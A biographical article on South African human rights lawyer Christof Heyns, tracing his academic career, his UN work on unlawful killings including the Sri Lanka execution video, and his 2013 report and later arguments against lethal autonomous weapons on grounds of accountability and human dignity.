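# Christof Heyns: human rights scholar and United Nations expert on autonomous weapons

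## Education, the University of Pretoria and rights won through struggle, 1959–2010

Christof Heyns (1959–2021) was a South African human rights lawyer who spent nearly all his working life at the University of Pretoria. As a United Nations expert on unlawful killing, he wrote the 2013 report that brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. How accurately it does so is an engineering question, but whether a state may hand over the decision to attack at all, and who answers for a wrongful death, are questions for the law on the right to life. Heyns came to artificial intelligence in weapons from that field, where lawyers had long asked the same questions about police officers and soldiers.

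The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, appoints unpaid independent experts called Special Rapporteurs, each of whom investigates one subject and reports back. Heyns was Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016. From 2017 to 2020 he sat on the Human Rights Committee, a separate body of 18 independent experts who monitor how governments comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. There he led the drafting of a text on peaceful assembly. Committees of this kind read the reports that governments submit on their own conduct, often alongside "shadow" reports from non-governmental organisations. They also occasionally publish general comments, which are authoritative interpretations of a right but do not themselves bind states.

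Heyns's field was human rights law. International human rights law governs how states must treat people at all times, and it limits the force that police may use. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs whom the parties to a war may attack and how. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter in circumstances where a police officer who fired would be committing a crime, so the lawful uses of a weapon depend heavily on which body of law covers it.

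### From state advocate to scholar of disobedience

Heyns was born in Cape Town on 10 January 1959 and went to school in Stellenbosch and Pretoria. His father, the theologian Johan Heyns, publicly opposed the Dutch Reformed Church's support for apartheid. In 1994 a gunman shot Johan dead at home, and the police never caught the killer.

Christof Heyns studied law and philosophy at the same time at the University of Pretoria. *A life interrupted*, by the colleagues who edited his memorial volume (Viljoen, Fombad and colleagues, 2022), gives the fullest dated account of his career. It lists an honours degree in philosophy and a law degree in 1982, a master's in philosophy in 1985, a master's in law from Yale in 1987 and a Doctor of Laws from the University of the Witwatersrand in 1991, with a thesis titled *A jurisprudential analysis of civil disobedience*. The Republic of South Africa's official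 profile for his Human Rights Committee candidacy, *Professor Christof Heyns*, calls the doctorate a PhD on the non-violent part of the struggle against racial domination, which is probably a looser description of the same work.

Between his philosophy studies and his doctorate, Heyns spent two years as a prosecutor for the apartheid state. He was a public prosecutor from August to December 1984, and then a state advocate in the office of the Attorney-General of the Transvaal until July 1986. These were years of emergency rule, with soldiers in the black townships. He later wrote a thesis on when a citizen may break the state's laws.

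His former teacher Johann van der Westhuizen recalled in *The place of Christof Heyns in the history of the Centre* that Heyns received an offer at Yale to inform for the security police. Someone close to him advised him to take it, since he was a poor student and could help fight communism. Heyns refused because he believed informing would defeat the purpose of academic discussion. In August 1987 he returned to Pretoria as a senior lecturer in the department of legal history, comparative law and legal philosophy, which van der Westhuizen headed. Karin van Marle, one of his students there, remembered in the Daily Maverick that his legal philosophy exam had a single question, "What is the law?"

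He also joined the new Centre for Human Rights. Accounts differ on whether he founded it. Viljoen and his fellow editors call him one of the founders, as does his colleague Duard Kleyn in *Christof and the Faculty of Law*, written with Boraine and Schoeman. Van der Westhuizen, the first director, dates the Centre to 1986, when Heyns was at Yale, and says he joined on his return. At that stage the Centre was little more than a group of unpaid volunteers in the law faculty, so "founder" is a fair word for anyone who built it up from there.

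When Heyns accepted an invitation to meet Thabo Mbeki and other leaders of the African National Congress (ANC) in Harare, a senior member of the Afrikaner establishment warned him that the trip could damage his career, but he still went.

### The struggle theory of human rights

Heyns set out his main philosophical idea, which he called a "struggle approach" to human rights, in a paper at a 2001 congress of legal philosophers in Amsterdam. His friend Murray Hofmeyr, in *Christof as friend*, traced the idea to Heyns's doctoral work and explained it through the philosopher Karl Jaspers's contrast between Galileo and Giordano Bruno. Galileo could recant because the facts of astronomy would come out anyway once more people had better instruments. Bruno, who died at the stake, was defending freedom of speech, a right that no instrument can detect. On Heyns's view, that right exists because people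 like Bruno refused to give way.

The paper equated human rights with legitimate resistance. Van Marle's *Struggle, refusal, narrative*, written after Heyns's death, sets out the steps of the argument. People justify human rights in many ways, but under any of these justifications the concept works as a counterweight to the power of the state and of society. It gives people a guide to action and a trigger for resistance. Heyns took the worldwide clampdown by authoritarian governments on human rights organisations as evidence that the idea is potentially revolutionary.

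Heyns held that people have a general duty to obey the state and that human rights mark the exceptions. If a constitution is a contract between a people and its government, human rights are the "escape clause". In a passage quoted in *The promises and limitations of law in guaranteeing freedom in Africa* (Kapapelo, 2021), he wrote that behind every rights claim lies the possibility of self-help, but that self-help is legitimate only when there is no other way left to protect the right.

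It follows that people make rights by resisting, and that governments and treaty drafters write down what the resisters have won. Heyns and his colleague Danie Brand had already applied this idea to their own country in *Introduction to socio-economic rights in the South African Constitution*. They argued that important bills of rights always come out of periods of struggle and express a shared resolve that the conditions behind the conflict must not return. South Africa's Bill of Rights stresses dignity and substantive equality and gives unusually strong rights to goods such as housing and food. They explained these features as a response to apartheid, which had systematically denied all of these things.

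The weak point is the word "legitimate", which has to separate a struggle for rights from any other revolt. Heyns defined it by history, which in his view "reflects beliefs that have stood the test of time". Van Marle had objected to this as early as 2004. She argued that this history was mostly Western and that Heyns was turning it into one grand story by which to judge everybody's resistance. She also thought that he treated writing rights into treaties as the end of political struggle, when it ought to be a beginning.

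The objection is serious. Heyns needed the word "legitimate" to avoid implying that any successful uprising creates rights, but the word requires somebody to decide whose history counts. His view that people have a responsibility to give direction to new struggles, as well as to protect the norms they have inherited, partly answers the objection. It leaves room for claims without a long history, but does not explain how to choose the deserving ones. Van Marle was milder in her later chapter, where she kept her doubts about the grand story but accepted that a struggle needs some institutional standing to change anything.

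The theory also leaves open why a person should have rights in the first place. Heyns took up that question in a 2018 essay for friends, "In defence of a partial faith". According to Hofmeyr, he argued that human rights rest on the idea that every individual is of immeasurable worth, so nobody may sacrifice one person's most basic interests to another person or to progress. He contrasted this with "dataism", a faith in technology that can calculate everything. He conceded that immeasurable worth is a value judgement, one that religion had taught for centuries, and he was unsure whether traditional faith could still support it. In his adaptation of Psalm 146, he warned against putting one's trust in robots.

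### A reporting duty in the Constitution

Heyns was impatient with theory that led to no plan, and the drafting of South Africa's 1996 Constitution gave him an opportunity. The drafters were divided over socio-economic rights, and much of the disagreement was about whether courts should enforce them. Supporters said that freedom of expression means little to someone dying of hunger. Opponents feared that a constitution full of promises the state could not pay for would discredit every right in it, and that judges would end up controlling the budget.

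Heyns wanted courts to enforce rights but thought this insufficient, because courts wait for a complaint and deal only with the case in front of them. He proposed adding a "domestic reporting system", which would do within South Africa what UN treaty bodies do from Geneva. Government bodies would report regularly on housing, health care and the like to the South African Human Rights Commission, an independent public watchdog, which would assess their record. Heyns and Brand called this "soft protection" because the Commission's decisions are not binding, unlike the "hard protection" of a court order.

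Brand's *Socio-economic rights in South Africa* gives Heyns's reasons for keeping the process at home. A local commission knows what the state can afford and what obstacles it faces. It represents the people to whom the government owes its first duty, and it can maintain a dialogue with officials that a distant committee cannot. Reporting, which Heyns called "a system of introspection and inspection", also forces a government to justify itself before anyone has sued.

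The proposal nearly failed. Van der Westhuizen, by then on the panel of experts advising the constitution-makers, passed it on and found that ANC politicians had become less keen on such ideas now that they were in government. They expected their opponents to use the Commission to embarrass them. Zak Yacoob, a fellow panellist, argued that the party had to do something for poor people, and the clause was included as section 184(3). Each year the Commission must require the relevant state bodies to report what they have done to realise the rights concerning housing, health care, food, water, social security, education and the environment. Heyns also suggested listing duties next to rights, as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does. One expert said he would emigrate if this passed, and it was not adopted.

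In practice section 184(3) has been a disappointment. The Commission produced nine reports, covering the years from 1997/98 to 2012/13, and after that only occasional short briefs on particular topics. When Brand surveyed the process in late 2021 it had "more or less ground to a halt". He and Heyns had been among the Commission's outside advisers for about five years, and he lists where it departed from their advice:

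- It asked every relevant state body about every listed right every year, when the advisers had urged it to start small or spread the load.
- It wavered between judging the government's record and merely collecting information, and eventually leaned towards collecting.
- It subpoenaed officials who reported late, which put at risk the cooperation that Heyns thought essential.
- It kept the original reports from non-governmental organisations, which could have helped to analyse them.

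Brand concludes that the idea petered out because the Commission did not follow Heyns's initial advice. Brand is not a neutral judge, since he gave some of that advice himself, and the Commission had a reasonable defence on the workload. It pointed out that the clause obliges it to ask about all the listed rights every year. The wording does read that way, so some of the trouble lay in the drafting. The late reports are harder to blame on either side, since no wording can make an unwilling department answer fully and on time.

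### What treaties change at home

Heyns directed the Centre for Human Rights from January 1999 to October 2006. He had already started its best-known event, a moot court competition in which African law students argue a human rights case before judges. Van der Westhuizen had told him it could never work because the continent lacked the infrastructure. The first round took place in Harare in 1992, after the Centre bought the local law faculty a fax machine, which ran out of paper a day or two before the event. Heyns also started a master's programme in human rights and democratisation that has trained more than 600 people from across Africa.

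Heyns believed that rights are won at home, and the research project closest to his theory examined what difference UN human rights treaties had made to people's lives in the countries that signed them. In 2000 and 2001 he helped to lead this inquiry for the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, tracing the effect of the main treaties in 20 states. He and Frans Viljoen published it as a book in 2002.

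It is hard to tell whether a treaty caused a change in the law, because a government may ratify a treaty and then pass a law it had intended to pass anyway. Observing the same system for longer helps a little. Heyns later organised a follow-up, with 20 researchers or teams based in the countries studied, to track how the treaties' impact had changed over the next two decades. He died on 28 March 2021 in Stellenbosch, where he was preparing the results for publication.

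He had the same preference for local knowledge in his work on Africa's human rights system, which he advised several times. He believed that regional bodies make international human rights less top-down. When few people knew the African system, he collected and published its scattered documents. According to *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)* (Bradlow and Viljoen, 2021), this established a field of study that had barely existed.

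After his time at the Centre, Heyns became Dean of Law. Bradlow and Viljoen give his term as 2007 to 2010, but the memorial volume gives a starting date of November 2006, which fits better with the end of his predecessor's term that year. As dean, he built up doctoral research and found money for full-time doctoral students. In August 2010, while still dean, he became the UN's Special Rapporteur on executions, according to the University of Pretoria's *Passing of a legal giant, Professor Christof Heyns* (2021). When he stepped down as dean in December 2010, he became founding co-director, and later sole director, of the university's Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa, where he brought together a group of doctoral students to work on the theme of "freedom from violence".

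## The executions mandate, 2010–2016: evidence, drones and the report on autonomous weapons

Heyns took over the executions mandate from Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University. A Special Rapporteur has three main tools. He can write to a government about a particular killing and publish the letter with any reply. He can visit a country and report on what he finds. He reports each year to the Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly, usually on a problem many countries share. Heyns's annual reports covered subjects such as the death penalty, the safety of journalists, armed drones and, in 2016 with a fellow Special Rapporteur, the management of protests. On the death penalty, he argued that international law now permits it only for intentional killing and is moving towards abolition, as Cecile Aptel and three other UN colleagues recall in the memorial volume edited by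 Viljoen and colleagues.

Heyns could not compel anyone to cooperate. A Special Rapporteur needs an invitation to enter a country and has no power to summon witnesses or order a prosecution. Governments often leave a rapporteur's letters unanswered, but the letters were a large part of the job. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary or Arbitrary Executions* (Heyns, 2011) sets out one year's correspondence and the accompanying papers in 482 pages.

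### The Sri Lanka execution video

The last 60 of those pages deal with one case. In August 2009 Channel 4, a British television station, broadcast about a minute of video that appeared to show Sri Lankan soldiers shooting bound and blindfolded Tamil prisoners. Sri Lanka's long civil war had ended that May. The government called the video a fake and cited four experts of its own, two of them military officers. Alston then engaged three specialists with no ties to Sri Lanka. They found strong indications that the video was real but listed four details they could not explain, and the government relied on those details to justify refusing an investigation.

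Heyns (2011), in *Investigations into a video footage*, reported that Channel 4 gave him a longer version of five minutes and 25 seconds on 30 November 2010. It contained the original clip, more shootings, many more bodies and the faces of some of the soldiers. The station would not name its source, to whom it had promised confidentiality.

Heyns went back to Alston's three specialists, who again worked without pay. When the government said it would find someone from outside that team more persuasive, he added a fourth, the video analyst Grant Fredericks. Each expert tested a different aspect of the film:

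- Jeff Spivack, a former police video analyst, examined all 2,411 frames for signs of tampering. He found five segments in the wrong order, but no editing within any of them. Two gunshots that he compared had different sound patterns, so nobody had dubbed the same effect over both.
- Daniel Spitz, a forensic pathologist, concluded that the film showed real people dying from close-range shots with high-powered rifles.
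- Peter Diaczuk, a firearms specialist, found that the recoil matched live ammunition.
- Fredericks compared the data of the old clip with the matching part of the new file. All but 270 of some three million characters were identical. He concluded that somebody had filmed on a mobile phone, probably a Nokia, and joined the segments with Philips software.

The longer film also cleared up the four puzzles. The file was dated July 2009, two months after the war, because a phone dates a compiled video by when it was edited. The same editing could have left the stray letter "A" in the last frames of the first clip. A dead man's leg had stayed upright because his ankle was resting against his other leg. Another man had moved when a soldier shot the person beside him because the bullet passed through that person and into him. Heyns added that a forger who wanted to discredit the army's conduct of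 the war would hardly have dated the film after the war ended.

Heyns concluded that the video was authentic and showed "definitive war crimes". He said the government had a case to answer, but stressed that he was finding nobody guilty, since only a court could do that. He called for investigations by Sri Lanka and by an independent international body. The government had argued that Channel 4 must first prove that it had supplied the original recording. Heyns replied that international law places the duty to investigate on the state, which is often the only party with access to the evidence. A state could not meet that duty by denying everything, or by asking people with ties to the government to comment on the film.

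The government sent an interim reply on 11 May 2011. It complained that the images in the expert reports had arrived as illegible scans of faxes, and that Heyns had used experts who had already taken a position on the first clip. Its technical objections were that Spivack had changed his mind after originally thinking the clip was an unedited recording from a Philips phone, and that Fredericks believed he had seen an optical zoom, which the Nokia model he named did not have. In Geneva at the end of May, the attorney general, Mohan Pieris, called the whole process "tainted with the fundamental vice of bias and partiality", as quoted in Channel 4 News' *Sri Lanka execution footage*. In an interview for UN News' *Sri Lanka* (2011), Heyns called the killings "textbook examples of extrajudicial executions".

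Some of the government's complaints were fair. Fredericks had publicly vouched for the first clip in 2009, so he was a poor choice for a fresh review. Spivack cautioned that it is very hard to authenticate a recording with high scientific certainty when nobody can verify where it came from. But the objections about the zoom and the make of phone concern the device that recorded the killings and do not explain how anyone could have faked the wounds. The government had also not questioned the independence of Alston's experts the first time.

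Sri Lanka refused Heyns a visa. Aptel and her co-authors believe that his work played a critical role in the findings of the UN Secretary-General's panel of experts on the war. One of them, Yasmin Sooka, sat on that panel and was in a position to know, but it reported in April 2011, while Heyns was still finishing his own note that month. They also write that he learned in his first years in the post that hardly any government defends arbitrary killing, so the dispute is nearly always about who killed the victim and how. Heyns therefore organised a revision of the Minnesota Protocol, the UN's manual for investigating suspicious deaths. Under the revised text, a state violates the right to life merely by failing to investigate such a death properly.

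In 2016 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights appointed Heyns and two others to investigate the violence in Burundi. The government declared them unwelcome, but they documented hundreds of cases of summary execution, torture and other abuses. Their report led to an international commission of inquiry.

### Drones and the killing of Osama bin Laden

On 2 May 2011, while Sri Lanka's government was preparing its reply, American forces raided a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and shot dead Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Nobody disputed who had killed him, but people disagreed about which body of law applied.

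Four days later Heyns and Martin Scheinin, the Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, issued a joint statement. They accepted that a state may use deadly force against terrorists in exceptional cases, as a last resort to protect life, but said the norm should be arrest, trial and punishment by a court. They asked the United States to disclose the facts, in particular whether the plan for the raid had allowed for capturing bin Laden.

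Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, answered that bin Laden was a lawful target because he led an enemy force in an armed conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda. He added that bin Laden still posed an imminent threat, which gave the United States a right to use force in self-defence. Koh also said that American troops would have accepted bin Laden's surrender if they could have done so safely.

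If Koh was right about the armed conflict, the soldiers could attack bin Laden until he surrendered or was too badly hurt to fight. If human rights law applied, they first had to make every effort to arrest him. Heyns told the Council in 2012 that whether an armed conflict existed had to be assessed country by country. He also reported that the American explanations had not clarified the exact circumstances of the shooting.

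Johan van der Vyver, who supervised Heyns's doctorate, defends him in the volume edited by Viljoen and colleagues. He argues that an armed conflict needs a defined battlefield and that the worldwide "war on terror" has none, so the United States had to arrest bin Laden and try him. Heyns and Scheinin themselves never called the killing unlawful, and they allowed that the United States might have good answers. Van der Vyver's battlefield requirement is also disputable, because the traditional test he sets out himself depends on how intense the fighting is and how well organised the parties are.

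Heyns took the same approach to drones. He accepted that their use could be lawful, in war and more rarely outside it, but he rejected the idea that a state may kill a suspected terrorist wherever it finds him. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned that this idea would treat the world as "a single, large and perpetual battlefield". The history of aircraft also worried him. Armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacks, but they changed their minds once the technology offered an advantage. He expected the same to happen with weapons that choose their own targets, which governments then said they had no plans to use.

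### How the 2013 report came about

Alston had raised the subject first, in a 2010 report where he called for urgent attention to the legal and moral implications of military robots and asked the UN to convene a group of experts. Heyns told the Council in 2012 that these technologies were spreading and that human rights lawyers had not studied them enough. He promised more research and consultation.

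Heyns started at home in Pretoria, where he brought together roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and international lawyers in 2012, according to the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014). "I needed to get up to speed on how these robots work," he said. In October 2012 Sarah Knuckey and two human rights centres at New York University's law school prepared background papers for him and hosted a meeting with American specialists. The European University Institute in Florence held another meeting in February 2013, with experts from other parts of the world. In the report's first footnote Heyns thanked his assistants Tess Borden, Thompson Chengeta, Jiou Park and Jeff Dahlberg. Chengeta, his doctoral student, was writing a thesis on the same topic.

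In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a large advocacy organisation, published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive that set conditions for developing them. Heyns drew on both. He also consulted members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a new coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a treaty banning the weapons. In *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2013), wrote that members gave him input on several occasions.

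### What Heyns recommended

Heyns called autonomous weapon systems "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. He doubted that they could reliably comply with the law, that anyone would be held responsible for the deaths they caused, and that machines should have the power to kill at all. He placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to use them.

The first was that the Council should ask every state to declare its own moratorium on LARs, covering at least their testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. Each moratorium would last until states had agreed on an international framework for the future of these weapons. The list omits research and development, although Heyns named them elsewhere in the report among the activities that arms treaties restrict. A state could therefore have continued both and still complied. Heyns blurred this point in his press statement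 of 30 May 2013, where he spoke of a pause in "development and deployment".

The second was a high-level panel, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights would convene "as a matter of priority". Its members would come from fields such as law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy and philosophy, and would publish a report within a year. Heyns wanted the panel to review the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate and propose the framework needed to end the moratoria.

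He also asked states to be more open about how they review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but they don't have to reveal the result. He suggested that robot developers should write codes of conduct.

Heyns asked for "a collective pause worldwide" rather than an immediate permanent ban, in a press statement that Wittes (2013) printed in full in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*. He set out the case for a ban alongside the opposing case that such weapons might save lives, and he thought it foreseeable that LARs could comply with the law in some circumstances. He commended the American directive as a form of moratorium, though it permitted development and use once officials had followed certain procedures. He left states to decide whether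 the eventual framework would be a ban or a set of rules.

### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

About two dozen states responded when Heyns presented the report in Geneva. Wareham describes this as the first debate on the subject in any multilateral forum, and she published transcripts of the delegates' remarks.

Pakistan's delegate went further than Heyns, calling for states to consider a ban modelled on the existing one on blinding laser weapons. The delegate said that a conflict in which one side's fighters face no danger is "one-sided killing". Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium. Cuba's written text had not mentioned it, so its delegate seems to have added the endorsement late. Brazil and Switzerland backed the panel.

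A larger group welcomed the discussion but avoided both commitments or doubted that a human rights body should lead it. Austria found the panel interesting but thought the Council was the wrong framework for it. China said international study of the issue was at a very early stage. The European Union wanted the discussion held in an arms control forum. France said it had no robotic weapons able to fire independently and did not intend to acquire any, but it questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner. The American delegate said the subject went beyond the Council's core expertise. He also pointed out that some weapons already met the report's basic definition, including the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which the United States had operated for decades. These systems can fire under human supervision without a separate human decision for each shot.

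The United Kingdom objected. Its delegate said that existing law was sufficient, that the Council should not deal with the matter and that his government had no plans to support a ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, reported that the UK had also rejected the moratorium. According to the transcript, the delegate never mentioned a moratorium, but a government that thinks the law sufficient has little reason to want one. No state opposed further discussion.

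### From the Council to the arms treaty talks

Brazil and France suggested holding that discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict or ban particular weapons. The CCW states held a meeting of experts on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, and Heyns was one of 18 invited experts who spoke. He told the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa that he had worried on the first day that the military experts would dismiss the problem as unreal or premature. They did not, and he said he had learned more from military people than from anyone else.

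By then he thought "meaningful human control" was the most promising idea. It would require that a person really govern each use of force, although he and others were still working out what that would involve. He remained active in the CCW talks until his mandate ended in 2016. Aptel and her co-authors say that he brought human rights concerns to the arms negotiators and the negotiators' concerns to human rights bodies.

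His institute correctly credits him with placing autonomous weapons on the Council's agenda, but he did not start the UN's work on them alone. Alston had raised the question at the UN three years earlier, and Heyns wrote that he was repeating and strengthening Alston's proposal for an expert group. Human Rights Watch had publicly argued for a ban before Heyns reported. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then lobbied the governments that would be speaking. Wareham, describing her own campaign's work, records a briefing for diplomats from 13 countries in April, letters to foreign ministers, and an event two days before the debate that drew representatives of 26 states. Nobody can tell how many delegates would have spoken without this lobbying. Heyns added an official report to which governments had to respond in a formal session, where two of them proposed the CCW.

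Heyns's colleagues disagree about whether the panel he proposed was ever created. Chengeta, in the volume edited by Viljoen and colleagues, says that it was created in 2016, when the CCW states agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Aptel and her co-authors, in the same book, say that Heyns asked for a panel under the High Commissioner but that the UN took up the issue mainly in disarmament talks. Their account is more accurate. The new group did share the panel's task of considering how the world should respond to these weapons, but it differed from Heyns's proposal in other respects. Its members represented governments, it answered to the parties to an arms treaty, and it had no duty to publish a complete answer within a year.

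The move to the CCW also narrowed the discussion. Chengeta notes that the talks have concentrated on armed conflict, whereas Heyns had asked the Council to consider peacetime as well. In 2014 Heyns said that he might have underestimated how soon highly autonomous weapons would reach the police, and that he planned to cover their use in law enforcement in his next report to the General Assembly "because it is coming".

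## Why a machine should not decide to kill: accountability and dignity

Heyns had several arguments against autonomous weapons, and they do not all support the same conclusion. Some would lose their force if the machines improved or if governments changed the rules on liability. His argument from human dignity would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. He set out most of the case in the 2013 report. Over the next four years, he worked on the dignity argument and moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban.

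### In, on and out of the loop

Heyns first distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured setting where its makers know what to expect. An autonomous system operates in open and changing surroundings, so nobody can fully predict what it will do, especially in battle or when it meets another autonomous system. He warned that the word "autonomous" can mislead, because these machines have neither free will nor moral agency.

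Heyns treated autonomy as a matter of degree and described it by the human's place in the decision loop. The operator of an armed drone is "in the loop", because a person chooses the target and fires. A person "on the loop" watches as the machine chooses targets, and can override it. When people are "out of the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets without them.

Heyns doubted that a human supervisor's veto is always an effective safeguard. Robots often decide in nanoseconds, and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. Heyns concluded that supervisors who lack the time and information to intervene are in effect out of the loop, and he counted their weapons as LARs.

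Even then, people stay in what he called the "wider loop", since they set the machine's goals and decide when to activate it. Heyns (2017) gave these decisions more weight in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. An officer who sends a robot into an area without civilians has already distinguished civilians from fighters, and someone who programs a weapon to find a particular face has already chosen the target. Heyns thought neither weapon was necessarily fully autonomous, though a long delay between launch and attack could change that.

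In the Council debate, the American delegate objected that missile defences already in service fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Heyns's position by 2017 helps answer this, because he no longer objected to every weapon that fits the definition. He objected only to those over which people have lost meaningful control, which he called "fully autonomous".

### Obeying the law of war

An attacker in war must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Heyns thought robots would have difficulty following either rule. They had inadequate sensors and a poor grasp of context, so they would struggle to recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. In many modern conflicts, an attacker can identify fighters only by interpreting their behaviour. Weighing civilian deaths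 against military advantage is harder still, because the value of a target changes during a conflict and lawyers judge the decision by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep their use of force within the law. He and others argued that machines could obey the law better than frightened people do. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once to survive. A robot could move closer and "shoot second", a phrase Heyns took from the writer Peter Singer, firing only if the stranger fired at it.

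Heyns conceded that humans do not always distinguish civilians from combatants better than machines do, and that robots do not act out of panic or revenge. In 2017 he called human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". He also accepted that commanders might have a duty to use machines that target better, as some human rights groups had argued for "smart" bombs over less accurate ones.

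Heyns thought that whether an autonomous weapon could comply with the law depended on the situation. A system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. To return fire, a machine has to find where the shots came from and consider who else is standing there. To tell the civilian from the fighter, it has to work out what the object is and what the person intends to do with it.

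Heyns expected machines to comply in more and more situations as the technology advanced. The argument from poor compliance can therefore justify keeping them out of particular situations while they do badly there, but not a permanent ban. He tried to strengthen it by holding machines to a higher standard than soldiers. In a 2015 speech to the CCW states, printed in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter of collected UN texts, he said there was no reason to replace a human with a machine that was only as accurate. But such a machine would still keep a soldier out of danger, which Heyns counted as a significant advantage for the right to life.

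### Who answers for a wrongful death

Heyns thought the right to life had two parts. States must not kill arbitrarily, and if they do, somebody must be held accountable. An arbitrary killing for which nobody can be held accountable therefore violates the right twice. Jailing or fining a robot would be pointless, so he considered which of the people involved could be held responsible.

Commanders are the obvious people to hold responsible for a robot's actions, since they already answer for their troops. But under the traditional rule, an officer is liable only if he knew, or should have known, that a subordinate planned a crime and then failed to prevent or punish it, and a robot does not plan crimes. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough to deserve criminal liability for what it did.

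Programmers cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will do with their software. Manufacturers employ a vast number of people to build such a machine, and probably none of them understands how all the parts interact. Some lawyers proposed that programmers and manufacturers should pay damages without proof of fault, much as the makers of defective products do. Heyns replied that product liability laws were largely untested on robots. He also thought it unfair to rely on the victims to sue, since they would have to do so from a foreign country and would often lack the money.

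If none of these people could properly answer for a death, nobody would, and Heyns thought that a weapon with this effect should be unlawful for that reason alone. But he also listed ways to close the gap. States could:

- decide who will be responsible before they use the weapon;
- install recording devices and review the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was;
- split responsibility among several people;
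- amend the rules on command responsibility;
- put more emphasis on the responsibility of the state than on that of individuals.

These remedies weaken the claim that autonomous weapons must leave a gap in accountability. A state can pay compensation without anyone proving which engineer made the mistake, and Heyns acknowledged that a robot's digital trail might allow closer scrutiny than soldiers usually receive. He later replied that responsibility depends on control. A government can name an officer in advance, but if that officer could neither foresee nor stop the attack, it is hard to see what he has done wrong. Heyns added that holding everyone responsible in effect leaves no one responsible.

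Heyns acknowledged that soldiers often escape punishment for unlawful killings, but insisted that accountability must at least be possible in principle, because otherwise people stop recognising the rule against such killings. His argument is convincing against weapons that nobody controls, but for other weapons it is a reason to keep better records and write clearer rules on liability.

### Lower barriers to war

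Most people do not want to die, lose relatives or kill anyone, and Heyns thought these feelings help restrain governments from going to war. A state that fights with robots puts fewer of its own people at risk, so the public may lose interest and leave the decision to officials, who will treat it as a question of money and diplomacy. He also questioned the usual comparison between robots and soldiers, because if the public would not support sending troops, the real alternative to sending robots may be not to fight at all.

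The obvious objection is that this would condemn any weapon that saves soldiers' lives, including precision bombs. Heyns answered that reducing the danger to one side is different from removing it. He doubted that "war" was still the right word when one side faces no danger. He added that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people.

This reply only partly succeeds. Heyns expected robots to work alongside soldiers at first, so the side using them would still have people at risk. Drone operators already face almost no danger, and he accepted that drones could be lawful. That leaves the prediction that states will fight more often when fewer of their own people are at risk. This is plausible, but Heyns gave no figures, and he would have needed some to show that deaths in the extra wars would outweigh the lives saved in each war.

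### Death by algorithm

Better technology or better law could answer much of this, so Heyns also asked in the 2013 report whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If it is, no level of technical competence can justify the weapons. The question applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians, because it is about how people come to be killed, even when the killing is lawful.

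Heyns looked for support in existing law. One of the Hague Conventions requires combatants to have a person in command. The Martens Clause, a long-standing rule of the law of war, protects people under "the principle of humanity" where no treaty covers the case. The philosopher Peter Asaro inferred from rules like these that the law implicitly requires a human decision before anyone uses lethal force. If he is right, every killing that a machine decides on is an arbitrary deprivation of life. The inference is disputable, because the people who drafted these rules assumed that humans would decide, having no alternative to consider, and did not explicitly prohibit machines from deciding.

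Heyns's own reason was that some human being should bear the moral cost of each death. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) argued that the use of force had always been intensely personal, because someone was present and decided on it. Drones took that person off the battlefield, and autonomous weapons would make him "psychologically absent" too. The chapter's subtitle is "living a dignified life and dying a dignified death". In his 2015 speech, he had explained the connection between dignity and death by pointing out that a state may not behead a prisoner, even one lawfully sentenced to death, because the manner of a death matters as well as its legality.

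The 2017 article developed the idea from African law. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives everyone an explicit right to dignity, whereas the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing. Heyns read the rights to life and dignity together and argued that the law protects a "dignified life", which is more than biological survival. He also thought Africa had a particular interest in the debate, because the affront to dignity would be worse if rich countries used these machines against poor ones.

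Heyns called killing by such a machine "death by algorithm." The computer attacks because its data match a pattern, and the target is interchangeable with anyone else who fits that pattern. Nobody has considered whether this particular killing is necessary. The victim also cannot hope for mercy. Heyns's example of mercy was Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Stigler could lawfully have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety.

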